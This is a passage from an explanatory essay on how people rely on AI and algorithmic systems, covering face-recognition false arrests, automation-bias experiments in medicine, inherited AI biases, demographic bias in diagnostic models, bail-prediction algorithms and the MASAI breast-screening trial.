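A check can also fail when officers do carry it out. After software wrongly linked Robert Williams to a theft from a Detroit shop, a detective put his photograph in a line-up. The security contractor who picked him out had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the footage used in the software search. The software had chosen Williams because he looked like the man in the footage, so it isn't surprising that the contractor made the same mistake. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest people on the basis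 of a face match followed directly by a line-up, and need separate evidence.

Comparing unfamiliar faces is harder than most people think. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues found that people made mistakes on more than half of the adult faces when they looked for a target among photographs that software had picked out as similar. Passport officers who used such software daily did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. The result suggests that choosing and training reviewers matters more than simply requiring a review.

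It is fairly clear that officers in these cases relied on a false match, acted on it and harmed the person they arrested, but none of the cases shows that a gap in training data caused the match. A face search can return false matches without any such gap. If two unrelated people had a one-in-ten-million chance of scoring as a match, whatever their race or sex, a search of 19 million photographs would return 1.9 false matches on average, and about 85% of such searches would return at least one. Better training data could lower that chance and make it more equal across race and sex, but officers would still need other evidence.

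### When the advice is wrong

People often accept a machine's answer even when they have information that contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. Experiments can measure this bias by deliberately giving people wrong advice, which would be unethical if their decisions affected real patients or suspects.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays. The clinicians had to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each saw two cases without help, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely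 whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw an explanation, an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of prediction added or took away:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
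| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of them highlighted parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have exposed the bias.

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it. If the same figures held in a hospital, predictions without explanations would make clinicians less accurate on average once more than about a fifth of cases fell into a model's blind spot, because $2.9/(2.9+11.3)\approx 0.20$. Real blind spots may be much smaller, in which case clinicians would be more accurate on average but less accurate for patients in the blind spot. Doctors treating real patients can also order more tests or ask a colleague, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain.

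*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) later reported a similar result with a language model. In the study, 44 doctors in Pakistan received advice from ChatGPT on six cases, and for half of the doctors the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Although all 44 had taken a course on using AI, the doctors given the flawed advice scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice was free of errors.

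Experience partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose it 82% and about 45% of the time. Because even experts were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, a hospital that relies on its radiologists to catch the system's mistakes would overestimate its protection if it measured their accuracy only without the system.

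### Bias that stays after the system has gone

Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute (2023) tested whether people keep a system's bias after they stop using it. In the three experiments of *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified simulated tissue samples as showing or not showing an invented disease. Some had help from a supposed AI system that always misclassified one kind of sample. They tended to follow it, and they kept making the same mistake when they later classified samples without it. Participants who never had the system's help made fewer such errors.

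The task was artificial, and the participants were not trained doctors. The experiments also measured the bias soon after the help ended, so they do not show how long it lasts. But if the effect occurs in hospitals, switching off a faulty system would not immediately remove its errors, and clinicians' later diagnoses could carry those errors into the next training set.

The timing of advice may matter. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge whether defendants were guilty. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more if it came before they had made their own judgement. An organisation could therefore ask reviewers to record an opinion before seeing the advice, which takes time but makes their check more independent.

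In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), a series of experiments with 1,401 people, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot studied a longer chain, in which an AI system learns a bias from some people and passes it on to others. Participants in one experiment glimpsed groups of faces and decided whether each group looked more happy or more sad on average. The groups were balanced overall, but participants initially called 53% of them sad. An AI system trained on their answers called 65% of them sad. New participants called about 50% of the groups sad at first, and about 56% after seeing that system's answers. People who saw other people's answers instead did not develop a significantly stronger bias.

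The system exaggerated the bias because, when a group of faces is hard to classify and its labels are slightly lopsided, the more common label is the best fit. The same process helped the weak players' chess model by removing blunders that the players did not share, but here it magnified a tendency that ran through the labels.

In another experiment, people saw pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, most of which showed white men. They picked a white man as the most likely financial manager about 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and about 38% afterwards. In a separate task, however, accurate AI improved people's judgements. The bias in these studies came from skewed labels and images. None of the experiments tested whether people adopt the gaps in a system's knowledge as readily as its mistakes.

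### Unequal diagnosis without patient outcomes

Medical studies usually measure a model's errors but not the decisions that follow from them. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yuzhe Yang and colleagues examined CheXzero, a 2022 model trained on chest X-rays and their accompanying reports. Across five datasets from different countries, it missed disease more often in women, Black patients and younger adults. It did worst on some combinations of these traits, missing about half of the cases among Black women for conditions such as an enlarged heart. The differences between groups were smaller for radiologists who read a sample of the images.

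The comparison with radiologists makes this more serious than an unequal error rate alone, because it shows that the images contained enough information for someone to do better. But the researchers did not follow a hospital that used CheXzero, so they could not say how many of the missed diagnoses a doctor would have caught, or whether any patient became sicker.

Language models raise the same difficulty. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 medically identical versions. One version gave no social information, and the others described the patient as, for example, Black, homeless or rich. The models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as doctors thought necessary. They recommended advanced scans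 more often for patients described as having high incomes.

Because only the description changed, it must have caused the difference in the advice. The experiment doesn't show which training text this difference came from, and newer models may respond differently. No patient received the advice, so the study could not measure harm. An unnecessary assessment might cause distress and delay, or a doctor might ignore the suggestion.

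### Compared with human decisions

Defenders of these systems reply that human judgement is biased too. Judges, doctors and witnesses also learn from incomplete experience, and nobody can measure a witness's error rate by running 3,914 test searches. On this view, a system that makes unequal errors may still be worth using if the people it replaces make more errors, or more unequal ones. This seems right as a standard for decisions, because refusing to use a flawed system also harms people, and those people are harder to identify.

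The best-known evidence comes from bail hearings. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013, then simulated what would have happened if it had decided whom to release. It could have cut crime by defendants awaiting trial (which they defined to include failing to return to court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. It could have done either while also reducing the racial disparity in who went to jail.

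Judges seemed to do badly partly because they released many people whom the algorithm rated as extremely risky. The algorithm was trained on far more cases than any one judge had seen, and a defendant's mood or appearance in court could not skew its predictions.

But because of selective labels, the simulation had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues checked their estimates by comparing strict and lenient judges. Their figures also apply only if judges always follow the algorithm's recommendations, and a judge given a risk score may follow it only sometimes. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no such benefit in a trial in another court, so a comparison from one court does not reliably predict the result in another.

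Average accuracy also leaves out how errors are distributed. Suppose that five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a good applicant has a $0.1^5$ chance, or one in 100,000, of being refused by all five. If all five buy the same system, and it always gives the same applicant the same answer, the chance is one in ten. Each lender's error rate is still 10%, but all five now refuse the people in the system's blind spot. Human decision-makers share prejudices too, so the real difference is smaller, but it disappears only if they all make the same mistakes.

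Stronger evidence for AI comes from the MASAI trial, reported by Veronica Hernström and colleagues in 2025, which tested a system on real patients in Swedish breast cancer screening. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two methods. In the ordinary method, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system rated each mammogram's risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest risk, and one read the rest.

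The AI-supported method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the ordinary method found 5.0, with a similar rate of false alarms and 44% less reading work for the AI-supported method. Finding more cancers is not automatically a benefit, since some would never have caused illness. Jessie Gommers and colleagues therefore reported in 2026 how many women were diagnosed with cancer in the two years between screenings. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The difference may be due to chance, but the trial, which did not measure deaths, ruled out a substantial increase.

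MASAI compared radiologists with and without AI support, which is the choice a screening programme faces. Unlike most of the other studies, it also measured something close to a health outcome. But it tested one AI system in one part of Sweden, and the researchers did not record the women's ethnicity, so the overall rate could hide a much lower one in a small ethnic group.
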